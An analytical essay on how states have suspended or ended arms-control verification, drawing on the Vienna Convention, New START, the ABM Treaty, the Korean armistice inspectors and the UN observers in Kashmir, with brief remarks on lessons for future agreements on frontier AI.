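# Calling an agreement obsolete: how states end arms-control verification, and what this implies for monitoring frontier AI

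## How arms-control agreements are checked and how they can lawfully end

An arms-control agreement is an agreement between states to limit how many weapons they hold, what kinds they hold, where they put them or how they test them. Each state accepts limits in return for the same limits on the others, so each has reason to check whether the others are complying. This checking is called verification, and the organisation, commission or inspection team that does it is called a verification body.

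Governments that want to leave an arms-control agreement, or to be rid of its inspectors, often argue that circumstances have changed: the enemy is different, the technology is different, or the job is done. An obsolescence claim is an argument that an agreement or its verification body no longer fits the facts and that states should therefore end or ignore it. Examples range from the Korean armistice of 1953 to Iran's dispute with nuclear inspectors in 2026. Such claims would probably arise again under any international agreement on frontier AI (the most capable AI systems of the day), which no treaty-based body yet checks. Finke (2026) observes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that people who propose limits on these systems have mostly worked on the limits themselves and have given little thought to how the limits would loosen or end. The limited experience available comes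 from older treaties.

### What verification consists of

The New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (New START), which the United States and Russia agreed to in 2010, limited each side to 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, deployed or not. *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), a note published for the American Society of International Law, describes how the two countries checked those numbers.

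Under the treaty, each side declared twice a year how many missiles, launchers and warheads it had deployed and at which bases, and notified the other whenever weapons moved between declarations. Every missile and bomber had its own identifier. Each side could make eighteen on-site inspections a year. A missile found at a base where the declaration did not place it would have indicated either a clerical error or cheating. Each country also had its national technical means, the treaty term for a state's own satellites and other remote sensors, and both promised not to interfere with the other's or hide weapons from them. Disputes went to a Bilateral Consultative Commission, which was to meet at least twice a year. By 1 February 2023 the two sides had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications.

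None of these parts can replace the others. Satellite images can show how many silos and submarines a state has, but not how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone, so checking a cap on warheads requires declarations and on-site inspections. An inspector sees one base on one day, and without a declaration has nothing to compare it with. Without a commission, a puzzling observation either goes unexplained or leads to a public accusation.

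A limit and the inspections that check it are separate commitments, and one can continue without the other. In March 2020 Washington and Moscow agreed to halt inspections because of the COVID-19 pandemic, but the caps stayed in force. In February 2023 Russia announced that it was suspending its participation (suspension means that a state stops carrying out a treaty without leaving it), but its Foreign Ministry promised to respect the caps. In such a case, the other side has fewer ways to check whether the promise is being kept. The reverse also happens. In Korea, neutral monitors stayed at their posts after one side had renounced the ban on new weapons that they had come to supervise.

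### The lawful ways out

The general rules on ending treaties are in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, concluded on 23 May 1969 and published by Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO (1980). The convention grew out of the 1966 *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. The commission attached a commentary to every article, which shows that the drafters mainly feared governments would look for pretexts to leave treaties. They meant the list of ways to leave a treaty to be exhaustive. A state may leave under the treaty's own terms or on a ground that general law recognises, and otherwise the treaty stays in force.

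The simplest way for a treaty to end is to expire. New START had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years. The parties extended it by the full five years in 2021, so it expired on 5 February 2026 without either party having to prove anything. Parties can also end a treaty at any time if they all consent. A treaty also terminates when all its parties conclude a later one on the same subject, if they intend the later treaty to govern or the two cannot both be applied. Many treaties contain a withdrawal clause, which lets one party leave on its own, usually after a notice period. If a treaty has no such clause, withdrawal is presumed not to be allowed unless the parties intended to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. In those cases, the withdrawing party must give at least twelve months' notice.

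A multilateral treaty does not end merely because its membership falls below the number needed to bring it into force. Breaking off diplomatic relations does not end a treaty either, except to the extent that the treaty needs those relations to operate.

Article 60 of the convention defines a material breach as either a repudiation of the treaty that the law does not permit or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. In a treaty between two states, a material breach by one entitles the other to invoke it as a ground for ending the treaty or suspending all or part of it. In a treaty among many states, a single injured state can normally only suspend the treaty, and only towards the offender. The International Law Commission saw that this rule would not work for disarmament treaties, because a state that rearmed in response to one party's violation would also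 break its obligations to all the others. So where one party's breach radically changes the position of every party, any other party may suspend its own obligations towards all of them without their consent.

The Commission explained that it preferred the word "material" to "fundamental" because a provision ancillary to a treaty's central purpose may still be what persuaded a state to sign. The commentary does not mention inspection, but inspection fits this description well. A government that accepted a cap on its missiles only because it could check the other side's loses something material when inspections stop, even if the other side still complies with the cap. The Commission was nevertheless wary of breach as a ground for ending treaties, noting that in many past cases the state alleging a breach had already decided to leave for other reasons. Even a serious breach does not end a treaty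 by itself.

For a government that wants to end inspections but keep a treaty's limits, material breach is the most convenient legal ground. Under Article 44 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a right of withdrawal applies to the whole treaty unless the treaty provides otherwise or the parties agree otherwise. Grounds such as changed circumstances can apply to individual clauses only if those clauses were not an essential part of the bargain, which is hard to argue about inspection. Article 60, by contrast, allows a party to respond to a material breach by suspending the treaty "in whole or in part". This may help explain why Russia, when it suspended New START in 2023, accused the United States of material breach as well as citing changed circumstances. The State Department denied any breach, called the suspension legally invalid and said Russia remained bound by the treaty.

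A state that relies on breach or changed circumstances must also follow a procedure. It must notify the other parties in writing of what it proposes to do and why, then wait at least three months, except in cases of special urgency. If another party objects, they must seek a peaceful settlement. If they haven't reached one after twelve months, any of them can start a conciliation procedure, which ends in a non-binding report. A state that learns of a breach or change but carries on as though nothing were wrong loses the right to invoke it later.

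Terminating a treaty frees the parties from future performance but leaves intact the rights and legal situations that past performance created. Suspending it frees them only while the suspension lasts, and during that time they must refrain from acts "tending to obstruct the resumption" of the treaty. Destroying verification records or dismantling monitoring equipment would seem to violate that duty.

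### "Extraordinary events" and "supreme interests"

Most arms-control treaties do not rely on these general rules. They have a standard withdrawal clause, whose wording goes back to the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union renounced nationwide missile defences, but each could withdraw if it decided that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject matter had "jeopardized its supreme interests" (Kirgis 2001, *Proposed Missile Defenses and the ABM Treaty*). The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has nearly the same wording, but the two treaties differ in how much notice a party must give and who must receive it.

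| Text | Notice period | Who receives the notice | What the notice must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT, Article X | 3 months | All other parties and the UN Security Council | A statement of the extraordinary events |
| ABM Treaty, Article XV | 6 months | The other party | A statement of the extraordinary events |
| Vienna Convention, Article 56: no withdrawal clause, but a right to leave is intended or implied | At least 12 months | The other parties | The intention to leave |
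| Vienna Convention, Article 65: breach, changed circumstances and similar grounds | At least 3 months, except in special urgency | The other parties | The proposed measure and the reasons for it |

These notice periods are short for nuclear weapons commitments. Finke, drawing on Koremenos and Nau's study of 86 international agreements, puts a four-month notice period at the 28th percentile, so the NPT's three months is shorter than most.

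In 2001, when the United States was preparing to leave the ABM Treaty, lawyers disagreed about whether anyone can overrule a state that declares its supreme interests in jeopardy. Kirgis thought the words "if it decides" appeared to let each party judge for itself, and noted that the treaty had no mechanism for reviewing the decision. André de Hoogh of the University of Groningen replied that when North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 1993, Russia, Britain and the United States questioned whether its reasons amounted to extraordinary events related to the treaty. He thought a court with jurisdiction could decide such a question. David Sloss, who had taken part in the American deliberations on North Korea, recalled instead that the three governments had reminded North Korea of its duty to state its reasons and had applied political pressure, but that nobody had challenged its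 legal right to decide for itself. Cédric van Assche of the Free University of Brussels took a middle position, arguing that a state may judge the significance of events for itself, but that a court can determine whether they occurred.

Van Assche's reading of the text seems the most natural, but Sloss's describes what happens in practice, because there is seldom a court with jurisdiction over such a dispute. The remaining constraint is the duty to give reasons, which is weak but puts the departing state's case on record, where the other parties can compare it with the facts.

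### Article 62, condition by condition

When a government argues that the world has changed, without using a withdrawal clause, it is in effect invoking Article 62, on fundamental change of circumstances. Lawyers call the older form of this doctrine *rebus sic stantibus*, "things standing thus". Under the article, a state may not invoke a change unless the change meets five conditions.

1. The change must be in circumstances that existed when the parties concluded the treaty. President George W. Bush spoke to this condition in May 2001 when he contrasted the Soviet threat of 1972, which he called "real and vivid", with a present in which Russia was no enemy.

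2. It must be fundamental. The convention has no definition of the word, as Kirgis points out, so most of the argument moves to the other conditions.

3. The parties must not have foreseen it. This is awkward for arms control, where negotiators expect new weapons and new rivals and often write amendment procedures and standing commissions into the text for that reason. A state that signed such a text will have trouble calling technical progress a surprise.

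4. The old circumstances must have been an essential basis of the parties' consent. It is not enough that the world is different; the difference has to touch something without which they would not have agreed. Some members of the International Law Commission wanted to add that a government's change of policy can never qualify. Others thought "never" too strong and gave the example of an alliance whose members have since changed sides. The Commission left the sentence out, believing that the definition already excluded mere changes of policy.

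5. The change must radically transform the extent of the obligations still to be performed. Here the wording leaves some room. The French text has *portée* where the English has "extent", and Kirgis notes that one could also translate it as "impact". On the English wording, a ban on missile defences asks the same thing of a state in 2001 as in 1972, namely to build none. If "impact" is right, a ban that once cost little may now leave a country open to attack from a third state, and that looks like a much heavier obligation.

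A state may not use the article against a treaty that establishes a boundary, or rely on a change that results from its own breach.

The Commission itself made the best case for having such a rule. If a long-lasting treaty comes to burden one party unfairly, the other refuses to revise it, and the law offers no relief, the burdened state may eventually act outside the law. The Commission therefore described the doctrine as a "safety-valve" and a way to press an unwilling party to compromise. But it expected the doctrine to be needed rarely, since most modern treaties are short-term or allow withdrawal on notice. It also recalled that the naval arms treaties signed at Washington in 1922 and London in 1936 had contained their own changed-circumstances provisions. National courts had often accepted the doctrine in principle but had always found some reason not to apply it in the cases before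 them.

### Two cases in the International Court of Justice

In two well-known cases, neither about weapons, the International Court of Justice considered whether a change of circumstances allowed a state to end a treaty. In one, the Fisheries Jurisdiction case, Iceland was trying to get out of a promise to let the court review its conduct, which is similar to a state ending inspections.

In 1961, after a confrontation at sea, Britain and Iceland exchanged notes in which Britain accepted Iceland's 12-mile fishing limit. Iceland, which intended to extend the limit later, agreed to give six months' notice of any extension and to let either side take a dispute about it to the International Court of Justice. In 1971 Iceland claimed exclusive fishing rights over its whole continental shelf and declared that the object and purpose of the promise to go to court had been "fully achieved". Its prime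 minister added that fishing techniques and legal opinion had changed. Iceland's argument had some force, because it had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in return for British recognition of the 12-mile limit. By 1971 states generally recognised such limits, so Iceland was still bound by a concession it would no longer have needed to make.

The International Court of Justice (1973) rejected Iceland's argument that the clause had lapsed. The clause had no fixed term, but the judges reasoned that Britain's right to sue lasted as long as Iceland might try to extend its fishing limits. Iceland had now done so, creating the kind of dispute the clause was written for, so the clause still applied. On the changed legal climate, the court observed that Iceland had already benefited from the parts of the agreement that Britain had carried out, and so owed its own part. The court also held that changes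 in fishing techniques could release Iceland only if they made performance essentially different from what it first undertook. New trawlers might affect who was right about the fishing grounds, but they did not change the duty to let a court hear the case.

The second dispute concerned a dam project, Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a system of locks on the Danube as a joint investment. Hungary stopped work in 1989, largely over environmental fears. Czechoslovakia went ahead with a scheme on its own territory, Variant C, which took between 80 and 90 per cent of the river's water. On 19 May 1992 Hungary gave notice that the treaty would end on 25 May.

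Hungary offered five grounds, among them necessity, material breach and changed circumstances. Its argument from changed circumstances, under Article 62, looked strong. The treaty had served "socialist integration", and socialism had since ended. The planned joint investment was now between two market economies, a unilateral scheme was replacing the joint system, and a project that the parties had thought compatible with nature had become, in Hungary's words, "a prescription for environmental disaster". Slovakia, which had inherited the dispute, replied that none of this changed the nature of the parties' obligations. The International Court of Justice treated Articles 60 to 62 as in many respects customary law, which binds states whether or not the convention applies to their treaty.

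The International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's argument in 1997. It held that the political conditions of 1977 were not so closely tied to the treaty's purpose that they formed an essential basis of consent. Advances in environmental knowledge were not wholly unforeseen, and the treaty had clauses that would have let the parties adjust the project. By fourteen votes to one, the court found that Hungary had no right to suspend and then abandon the works in 1989.

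The Court found that Czechoslovakia had also broken the treaty. Czechoslovakia had defended Variant C as, among other things, a countermeasure, which is an otherwise unlawful act taken in response to another state's wrongful act. The judges accepted that Hungary had acted wrongfully and that Czechoslovakia had asked it to resume work, but found that taking so much shared water was out of proportion to the injury. The treaty remained in force even though both sides had broken it. The Energy Charter's *Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT) in relation to Article 62*, a note on leaving an energy treaty, summarizes the Court's reading of Article 62 as a well-established rule that states may invoke only in exceptional circumstances.

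This reasoning may not fully apply to weapons. A dam does the same job whoever governs the two banks, but a treaty between two nuclear rivals exists because they are rivals, so a departing state could fairly argue that the rivalry was the essential basis of its consent. It would still have to show that the parties had not foreseen the change, and Hungary's environmental argument failed on that condition.

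### Obsolescence works only through consent

The International Law Commission considered whether to recognise obsolescence, or "desuetude" (long disuse), as a separate ground for ending a treaty, and decided against it. One of its earlier documents had included the term in a section heading, beside duration and termination. Obsolescence may be the factual cause of a treaty's end, but the legal basis is the parties' consent to abandon the treaty, which lawyers infer from the parties' conduct.

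A treaty therefore becomes obsolete only when all its parties treat it as obsolete, and one party's claim is not enough. The parties stop filing declarations, stop convening the commission, and do not protest each other's departures from the text. As long as one party still demands performance, the parties have not all consented to end the treaty, however outdated the others consider it.

Governments have argued that a treaty was out of date while accepting that they could not end it alone. In the Free Zones case, which the Permanent Court of International Justice decided in 1932, France claimed that changed circumstances had made old arrangements on its border with Switzerland outdated. Yet it accepted that the doctrine of changed circumstances did not let a state denounce a treaty unilaterally, and that the change had to be acknowledged in an agreement or a judgment. The Court ruled against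 France, partly because it had waited too long after the changes to complain. When China denounced a sixty-year-old treaty with Belgium on similar grounds, the Belgian government answered that China should first have sought a revision through the League of Nations or a ruling from the Court. The two countries settled the dispute by signing a new treaty.

### Six kinds of obsolescence claim

The claim that an agreement belongs to the past can mean at least six different arguments, each of which requires different things to be true to succeed.

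- The threat has gone. This was Bush's theme in May 2001, when he argued that the ABM Treaty "enshrines the past". In law it is a claim about the essential basis of consent. In the event Washington did not need to prove it, because it used the withdrawal clause.

- A rival is not bound. Two parties restrain themselves while a third state builds freely. American officials have made the point about China, whose growth the Defense Department expects to leave the United States facing two major nuclear powers by the 2030s. Finke thinks that a non-signatory with a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories is one likely way for an AI agreement to meet the conditions of Article 62. The difficulty is that everyone knew at signature who had not signed.

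- Technology has moved on, so that the text limits things that no longer matter or misses things that do. Iceland's point about fishing techniques was of this type. It is often true, and often foreseen.

- The purpose is fulfilled. Iceland tried this as well. It is hard to test, because treaties rarely state what completion would look like. Finke examined agreements from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement on climate and found none with particular criteria for ending the treaty as a whole.

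- The other side's conduct has emptied the bargain. This is a claim of breach in the language of changed times, and it depends on evidence about what the other side did. Russia's statement of February 2023 combined the two, alleging American violations and a hostile American policy that contradicted the treaty's preamble.

- The term has run out. Here the departing state needs no legal argument at all. The dispute is over whether to extend or replace the agreement, and a government that would rather do neither has only to wait.

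A government may well use several of these at once. It is useful to separate them because evidence for one is often not evidence for another. For example, evidence that a rival outside the treaty is arming does not show whether the partner inside it has cheated.

### Four questions to put to any such claim

A state that calls an agreement obsolete should point to a change in the world since the parties signed that others can check. A new government with new preferences is also a change, but the drafters of Article 62 meant to exclude changes of that kind.

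A state cannot successfully plead a fundamental change of circumstances if the parties foresaw the change, even if the change has made the agreement a heavy burden. The negotiating record may show that they foresaw it, and so may the text, if it has an amendment procedure or a commission with power to adapt the rules.

The Vienna Convention does not require a state to try to amend an agreement before withdrawing from it, but Belgium's reply to China shows why trying matters. A state that proposes an amendment and is refused has a much better case than one that never asked. Whether a state tried is also some evidence of whether it wanted a better agreement or no agreement at all.

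A fully lawful withdrawal can still leave everyone worse informed. Satellites keep flying after a treaty ends, but states are no longer bound by their promise not to hide from them. Inspections and data exchanges usually stop, and inspectors may then lose what they call continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where controlled items are. A gap of a few months in that record can be very hard to close, because returning inspectors can count the items present but may be unable to find out what was removed while they were away.

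## Korea and Kashmir: ceasefire monitors declared outdated, 1953 to today

An armistice ended the fighting in the Korean War on 27 July 1953 but left the political conflict for a later conference. The armistice was between the North Korean and Chinese forces and the United Nations Command, the American-led force that had fought for South Korea. To keep either side from using the truce to prepare another attack, paragraph 13(d) banned both from bringing reinforcing aircraft, armoured vehicles, weapons or ammunition into Korea. They could replace what had been worn out or used up, but only "piece-for-piece of the same effectiveness and the same type".

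That rule can work for a short truce, but the two sides never reached a peace settlement. Under paragraph 62, the armistice stayed in force until they amended or replaced it, so the rule freezing weapons at the models of 1953 had no end date.

### Inspectors at ten ports

*The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC* (Jonsson, 2006) describes how the parties meant to check the rule. Each side had to report every incoming shipment, and what it replaced, to the Military Armistice Commission, made up of officers from both sides, and to the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission. The UN Command nominated Sweden and Switzerland to the neutral commission, and the other side nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. "Neutral" meant only that a country's troops had not fought in Korea. The neutral commission had twenty inspection teams. Ten were stationed at the ports of entry through which all replacements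 were supposed to pass, five in each half of Korea. The other ten were mobile and could investigate reported violations elsewhere.

The fixed inspection teams could see less than 1 per cent of the land border and coastline, according to a calculation cited in *Peace-keeping in the Korean Peninsula* (Jonsson 2009). North Korea's main port and its capital's airport were not on the list of ports open to inspection. At the listed ports, the northern authorities required two hours' notice and refused to show original documents. At Manpo, on the Chinese border, inspectors checked about four trains a week, and the contents always matched the declaration exactly.

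The mobile teams did little better. In October 1953 the UN Command asked for an inspection of Uiju airfield, where it believed the North was hiding newly imported jet fighters. The Polish and Czechoslovak members delayed the visit. When a team got there, the Swiss member asked for the airfield's flight log to see whether the aircraft there had arrived before or after the armistice. The base commander refused, and the four countries could not agree on a report.

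Inspection in the South began better but then failed too. From April 1954 the UN Command also withheld original documents. The South Korean government regarded the Polish and Czechoslovak inspectors as spies and organised mass demonstrations against them. The Command, which was responsible for the inspectors' safety, restricted their movements. In early 1956 the head of the Swiss delegation described an inspection from a helicopter whose windows were covered with dark material. The helicopter circled a harbour at about 50 metres while an American officer held the door slightly open, then flew back.

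### The end of inspections in 1956

On 31 May 1956 General Robert Gard, the UN Command's senior member on the armistice commission, announced that the Command was suspending the provisions on the neutral inspectors in South Korea. He said that the North had obstructed inspections and imported weapons illegally, with Polish and Czechoslovak help. The Command's report to the United Nations, summarised in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the decision, called the suspension a "remedial step" by one party to a contract that the other had not kept. It was to last as long as the other side remained in default.

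The Vienna Convention, which came thirteen years later, would call this a partial suspension for material breach. Jonsson also records that the Command made a second argument that summer, closer to a fundamental change of circumstances. It held that conditions had changed so much since 1953 that carrying out the provisions was no longer consistent with its self-preservation.

The accusation of breach was well founded, although the inspectors had never been able to confirm it. Between July 1953 and May 1955, the UN Command reported 16,141 movements of combat aircraft into and out of Korea. The other side reported none, but American intelligence estimated that the other side had brought in more than 400 aircraft. Two North Korean pilots who had defected supported the charge. Given the helicopter, the Command's claim that it had itself cooperated fully with the inspectors is much harder to accept.

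North Korea replied that paragraph 61 required both commanders to agree to any amendment. The neutral commission voted unanimously to withdraw its teams "provisionally" from both halves of the country, and by 12 June they were all back at Panmunjom, the meeting place in the demilitarised zone. The North insisted that the teams kept the right to return. That November, after shooting down a South Korean aircraft that had crossed the line, it asked for a mobile team. Poland and Czechoslovakia voted to send one, Sweden and Switzerland voted against, and no team went.

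### Ageing weapons and the statement of 1957

Gard had promised that the UN Command would keep complying with paragraph 13(d). It did so for about a year, while officials in Washington argued over what to do about weapons that were becoming obsolete.

The Pentagon had a strong case, because a side that obeys a rule allowing only like-for-like replacement slowly disarms as its weapons go out of production. Gray's *Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of Defense for International Security Affairs*, from late 1956, contends that the United States had replaced only like with like and reported all of it, while its opponents flew jets that they had not had in Korea before the armistice. Gray argued that it made no sense to require that a 1953 weapon be replaced in 1966 by one that nobody made any more. In spring 1957 American diplomats told allied governments, in a telegram held by the National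 Security Archive, that the war had been fought largely with Second World War equipment, much of it out of production, and that without current types the forces in Korea would "deteriorate into impotency".

But most of this problem could be solved without abandoning the armistice paragraph. Murphy (1956) wrote in *Letter From the Deputy Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs* that the State and Defense Departments had agreed since June 1955 on a "reasonable and conscientious construction" of the armistice, which would allow obsolete equipment to be replaced with its nearest modern equivalent if the old model no longer existed. According to Bowie, in *Memorandum to the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Cutler)*, the State Department was willing to approve every item on the Pentagon's list under that reading except the 280 mm "atomic cannon" and the Honest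 John rocket, both of which could fire either conventional or nuclear warheads.

Neither reason for abandoning the paragraph justified those two weapons very well. They were not modern versions of anything the United States had in Korea in 1953, and they did not match what the North had done. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had reported in October 1956 that there was no evidence of atomic warheads or ground-based atomic launchers in the North. Gray fairly answered part of this objection by pointing out that the State Department had already accepted new aircraft that could carry atomic bombs.

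On 28 November 1956, Herman Phleger, the State Department's Legal Adviser, told the Pentagon's lawyers that bringing in the two weapons would violate the paragraph, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Washington, November 28, 1956* (1956). He did not think the United States should be bound forever by terms that had become "outmoded and impossible to live with". He added that Northern breaches entitled it to suspend or end the armistice, but that doing so would also free the other side. According to a Pentagon lawyer's note of the meeting, however, Phleger raised no legal objection and called the matter purely one of policy. Whichever record is right, both departments' lawyers agreed that the decision was political and military.

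On 21 June 1957 General Homer Litzenberg read a statement to the armistice commission. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the meeting, he listed alleged violations and then announced that the UN Command no longer considered itself bound by paragraph 13(d). This would last "until such time as the relative military balance has been restored" and the other side had shown by its actions that it was willing to comply. The North Korean general opposite him called the announcement an attempt to wreck the armistice and turn the South into an atomic base.

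The Command formally cited a breach of the agreement as its reason, although much of the private discussion had been about its ageing weapons. Breach was easier to argue in public because it put the blame on the other side and allowed the Command to call the step temporary.

The modernisation programme at first left out the two disputed weapons. On 30 June, Lemnitzer (1957) complained in *Telegram From the Commander in Chief, United Nations Command* that he had hoped for no restrictions at all. In January 1958 the press reported that nuclear weapons had arrived in South Korea, and on 3 February the army paraded Honest John missiles and atomic artillery near Seoul. Matador missiles followed in December. When North Korea demanded their removal, the Command answered that the North was still violating the paragraph.

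The South Korean scholar Kim Bo-Young, whom Jonsson cites, thinks the Command ended inspections in 1956 to clear the way for such weapons, which would make the breach a pretext. Some evidence supports this. In January 1955 the UN commander had already proposed abolishing the neutral commission and cancelling the limits on troops and weapons, and the US Army had backed him. But the Defense Department rejected the idea at the time as legally and politically undesirable, and the State Department spent the next two years trying to keep new equipment within the agreement's terms. The violations were real, but some officers would have wanted to drop the paragraph even if there had been none.

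Ending the port inspections in 1956 did little harm to monitoring, because the inspectors had seen so little. The June 1957 statement did more harm, because the UN Command then stopped reporting its shipments. The Command had sometimes reported carelessly, but much more fully than the North, which kept filing reports that Jonsson calls falsified.

### What is left of the neutral commission

The Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission stayed open in Korea, but the Swiss delegation fell from 96 people to 14 in June 1956. From then on, the members mostly checked each side's arithmetic, and their weekly meetings lasted two to four minutes. When North Korea complained about American nuclear weapons in South Korea in 1958, Poland and Czechoslovakia wanted the commission to express concern, while Sweden and Switzerland said the subject was outside its mandate. The commission eventually forwarded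 the complaint with a note that it had "considered" the letter. The head of the Swedish delegation thought both sides wanted to keep the commission because it showed, if nothing else, that the armistice was still in force.

In the 1990s North Korea turned against the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission. It expelled the Czech delegation in 1993, the year Czechoslovakia split, and the Polish delegation in 1995. It also left the Military Armistice Commission in 1994. During these years it was in a separate dispute with nuclear inspectors.

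This reversed the positions of the 1950s. In 1956 North Korea praised the neutral commission as a guardian of peace, while South Korea's National Assembly voted unanimously to expel it. In November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Senior officials of S. Korea, Switzerland discuss N. Korea situation* (2026), a South Korean deputy foreign minister thanked Switzerland for seven decades of work on the commission. Better inspections can't explain the change, since the commission's inspections had ended in 1956. Which government favored the commission seems to have depended on which had more use for the armistice.

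The commission is still based at Panmunjom, and the Swiss foreign minister met the head of its Swiss delegation on a visit to the region in October 2026 (Delo, *Švica je v Severni Koreji ponovno odprla predstavništvo*). The UN Command stopped observing one paragraph of the armistice in 1957 but still relies on the rest. In January 2026 it objected to a South Korean bill that would let Seoul admit civilian visitors to the demilitarised zone, arguing that the armistice gives the UN commander control of access (KBS World, *El Comando de la ONU enfatiza su jurisdicción sobre la DMZ*).

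### The observers in Kashmir

In January 1949 the UN sent a military observer group to supervise a ceasefire between India and Pakistan in Kashmir, which both countries claim. India maintains that the group lost its purpose when the two countries signed the Simla Agreement on 2 July 1972. On 9 October 2026 the Indian foreign ministry repeated that the group had "outlived its relevance" (ETV Bharat, *'Outlived Its Relevance' After Simla Agreement*, 2026).

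India argues that the Simla agreement has replaced the 1949 ceasefire agreement. At Simla, India and Pakistan undertook to settle their differences through bilateral negotiations or other peaceful means that both accept, and not to alter the situation unilaterally before a final settlement. If they have agreed to deal with each other directly, India can reasonably ask why outsiders appointed to monitor the 1949 ceasefire should continue to do so. That ceasefire had also failed to prevent another war in 1971.

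The Simla Agreement could replace the earlier monitoring arrangement only with the consent of both parties, and Pakistan denies having given it. The Simla terms, as set out in The Tribune's *UNMOGIP outlived its relevance after Simla Agreement*, do not mention the observers. They allow any peaceful means the two sides accept, which could include a UN mission if India agreed to one. The UN maintains that only the Security Council can end the observers' mandate, and the Council has not done so.

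In May 2025, weeks after Pakistan and India had fought again, Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, called for the UN observer group (UNMOGIP) to have a stronger presence and role (Business Recorder, *Pakistan for strengthen presence and role of UNMOGIP*). In March 2025, Pakistan's envoy had argued at the Security Council that Kashmir was still on the Council's agenda and that the Council's resolutions promised a plebiscite (Dawn, *Pakistan pushes UNSC for 'just and lasting' settlement of Kashmir dispute*). A UN mission on the ground supports that claim, which gives Pakistan a further reason to want it there and is part of why India objects to it. On 6 October 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres visited the group in Islamabad and called its presence on both sides of the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, "essential" (News, *UN chief visits Pakistan, India ceasefire monitoring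 mission in Islamabad*, 2026).

Pakistan lets UNMOGIP's observers monitor the line in Kashmir and India does not, according to *Pakistan calls for strengthening of UNMOGIP* (The Nation, 2019). The group had 44 observers at the time. India has never needed to win the legal argument, because it can decline to use the group. The UN Command did much the same in Korea when it stopped admitting inspectors and filing reports. In both places the monitors kept their mandate but lost the cooperation that made it useful. The other side had a reason to keep them, because it could cite them as evidence that the old arrangement still bound everyone.

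However, a ceasefire monitor that one side has declared outdated can still do more of its job than an arms inspectorate can in the same position. Observers on one side of a line can hear shelling from the other and see troops moving near it. In August 2019 the UN observer group in Kashmir reported increased military activity along the line, and Guterres's spokesman cited the report when he appealed for restraint, according to Moneycontrol's *UN chief Antonio Guterres appeals to India, Pakistan to exercise restraint*. An inspector at Pusan, in the south of Korea, could not detect fighter aircraft arriving in the North by rail from China. India's claim also did not challenge the ceasefire itself, whereas the UN Command gave up the limit on weapons a year after it had ended the inspections.

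## The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the biological weapons protocol, 2001–2002

Unlike the UN Command, which stopped observing the Korean armistice's limit on weapons without formally leaving the armistice, the United States formally withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, its 1972 agreement with the Soviet Union to restrict defences against long-range missiles. For much of 2001, President George W. Bush described the treaty as a relic of the Cold War, but the United States made a different argument in the diplomatic notes that ended it.

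### What the treaty banned and how the parties checked it

In the treaty, signed in Moscow on 26 May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised not to defend their whole territory against strategic ballistic missiles, roughly those able to reach the other side's homeland. Each could defend two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with at most 100 interceptor missiles at each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site. The Soviet Union kept its defences around Moscow, and the United States kept the right to defend a missile field in North Dakota. The treaty also banned defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land, and neither country could transfer its systems to allies.

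The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty committed the United States and the Soviet Union to stay vulnerable to each other's missiles. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* (2000) explains the reasoning. If one side built widespread defences, the other would add missiles to overwhelm them, so neither would accept limits on its missiles without limits on the other's defences. The two governments therefore agreed to freeze their missile launchers at the same time as they limited defences. Boese (2002) recalled in *U.S. Withdraws From ABM Treaty; Global Response Muted* that most countries, including the United States, called the treaty a "cornerstone of strategic stability" until Bush took office.

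Robert Joseph, who led the work on withdrawal on Bush's National Security Council staff, thought events had disproved this theory. At an anniversary event, he argued that the largest expansion of Soviet nuclear forces came after the treaty was signed (transcript in Haislmaier and Holmes, 2013, *The 10th Anniversary of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Withdrawal*). The expansion was real, but the 1972 freeze covered launchers and left both sides free to put more warheads on each missile. The expansion also doesn't show how many more weapons the Soviets would have built against an opponent with missile defenses.

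The treaty had no inspectors. Each side monitored the other by national technical means, such as satellites, and promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or hide things from it. This suited the treaty, which mostly limited large radars and fixed launchers that satellites can photograph. According to Boese, in *Missile Defense Post-ABM Treaty*, the negotiators left laboratory research alone because neither side could have verified a ban on it. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in the Siberian interior, although the treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's periphery. The satellites had caught a serious breach, but the Soviet government did not admit the violation and agree to take the radar down until 1989.

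Questions about compliance went to a Standing Consultative Commission, which was also to consider "possible changes in the strategic situation" and proposals for amendments. The parties agreed to review the treaty together every five years. At the first review, they found that it needed no amendment, according to an official history.

### The case that the treaty was out of date

Bush (2001), in *Remarks at the National Defense University*, made the case on 1 May. In 1972 the Soviet Union had almost 1.5 million troops in Eastern Europe, and most of the few other nuclear powers were American allies. By 2001 the Soviet Union was gone and three of its former satellites had joined NATO. Bush said the most urgent threat came from a small number of missiles held by governments such as Saddam Hussein's. He asked his audience to imagine the Gulf crisis of 1990 if Iraq had been capable of nuclear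 blackmail. Retaliation might not deter such a ruler, he argued, so the United States needed missile defences as well. He also promised deep cuts in nuclear weapons and offered to cooperate with Russia on early warning and perhaps on missile defence.

This was a serious argument. A defence against a handful of missiles would be much smaller than one against thousands and would threaten Russia much less, but the treaty banned territorial defences of either size.

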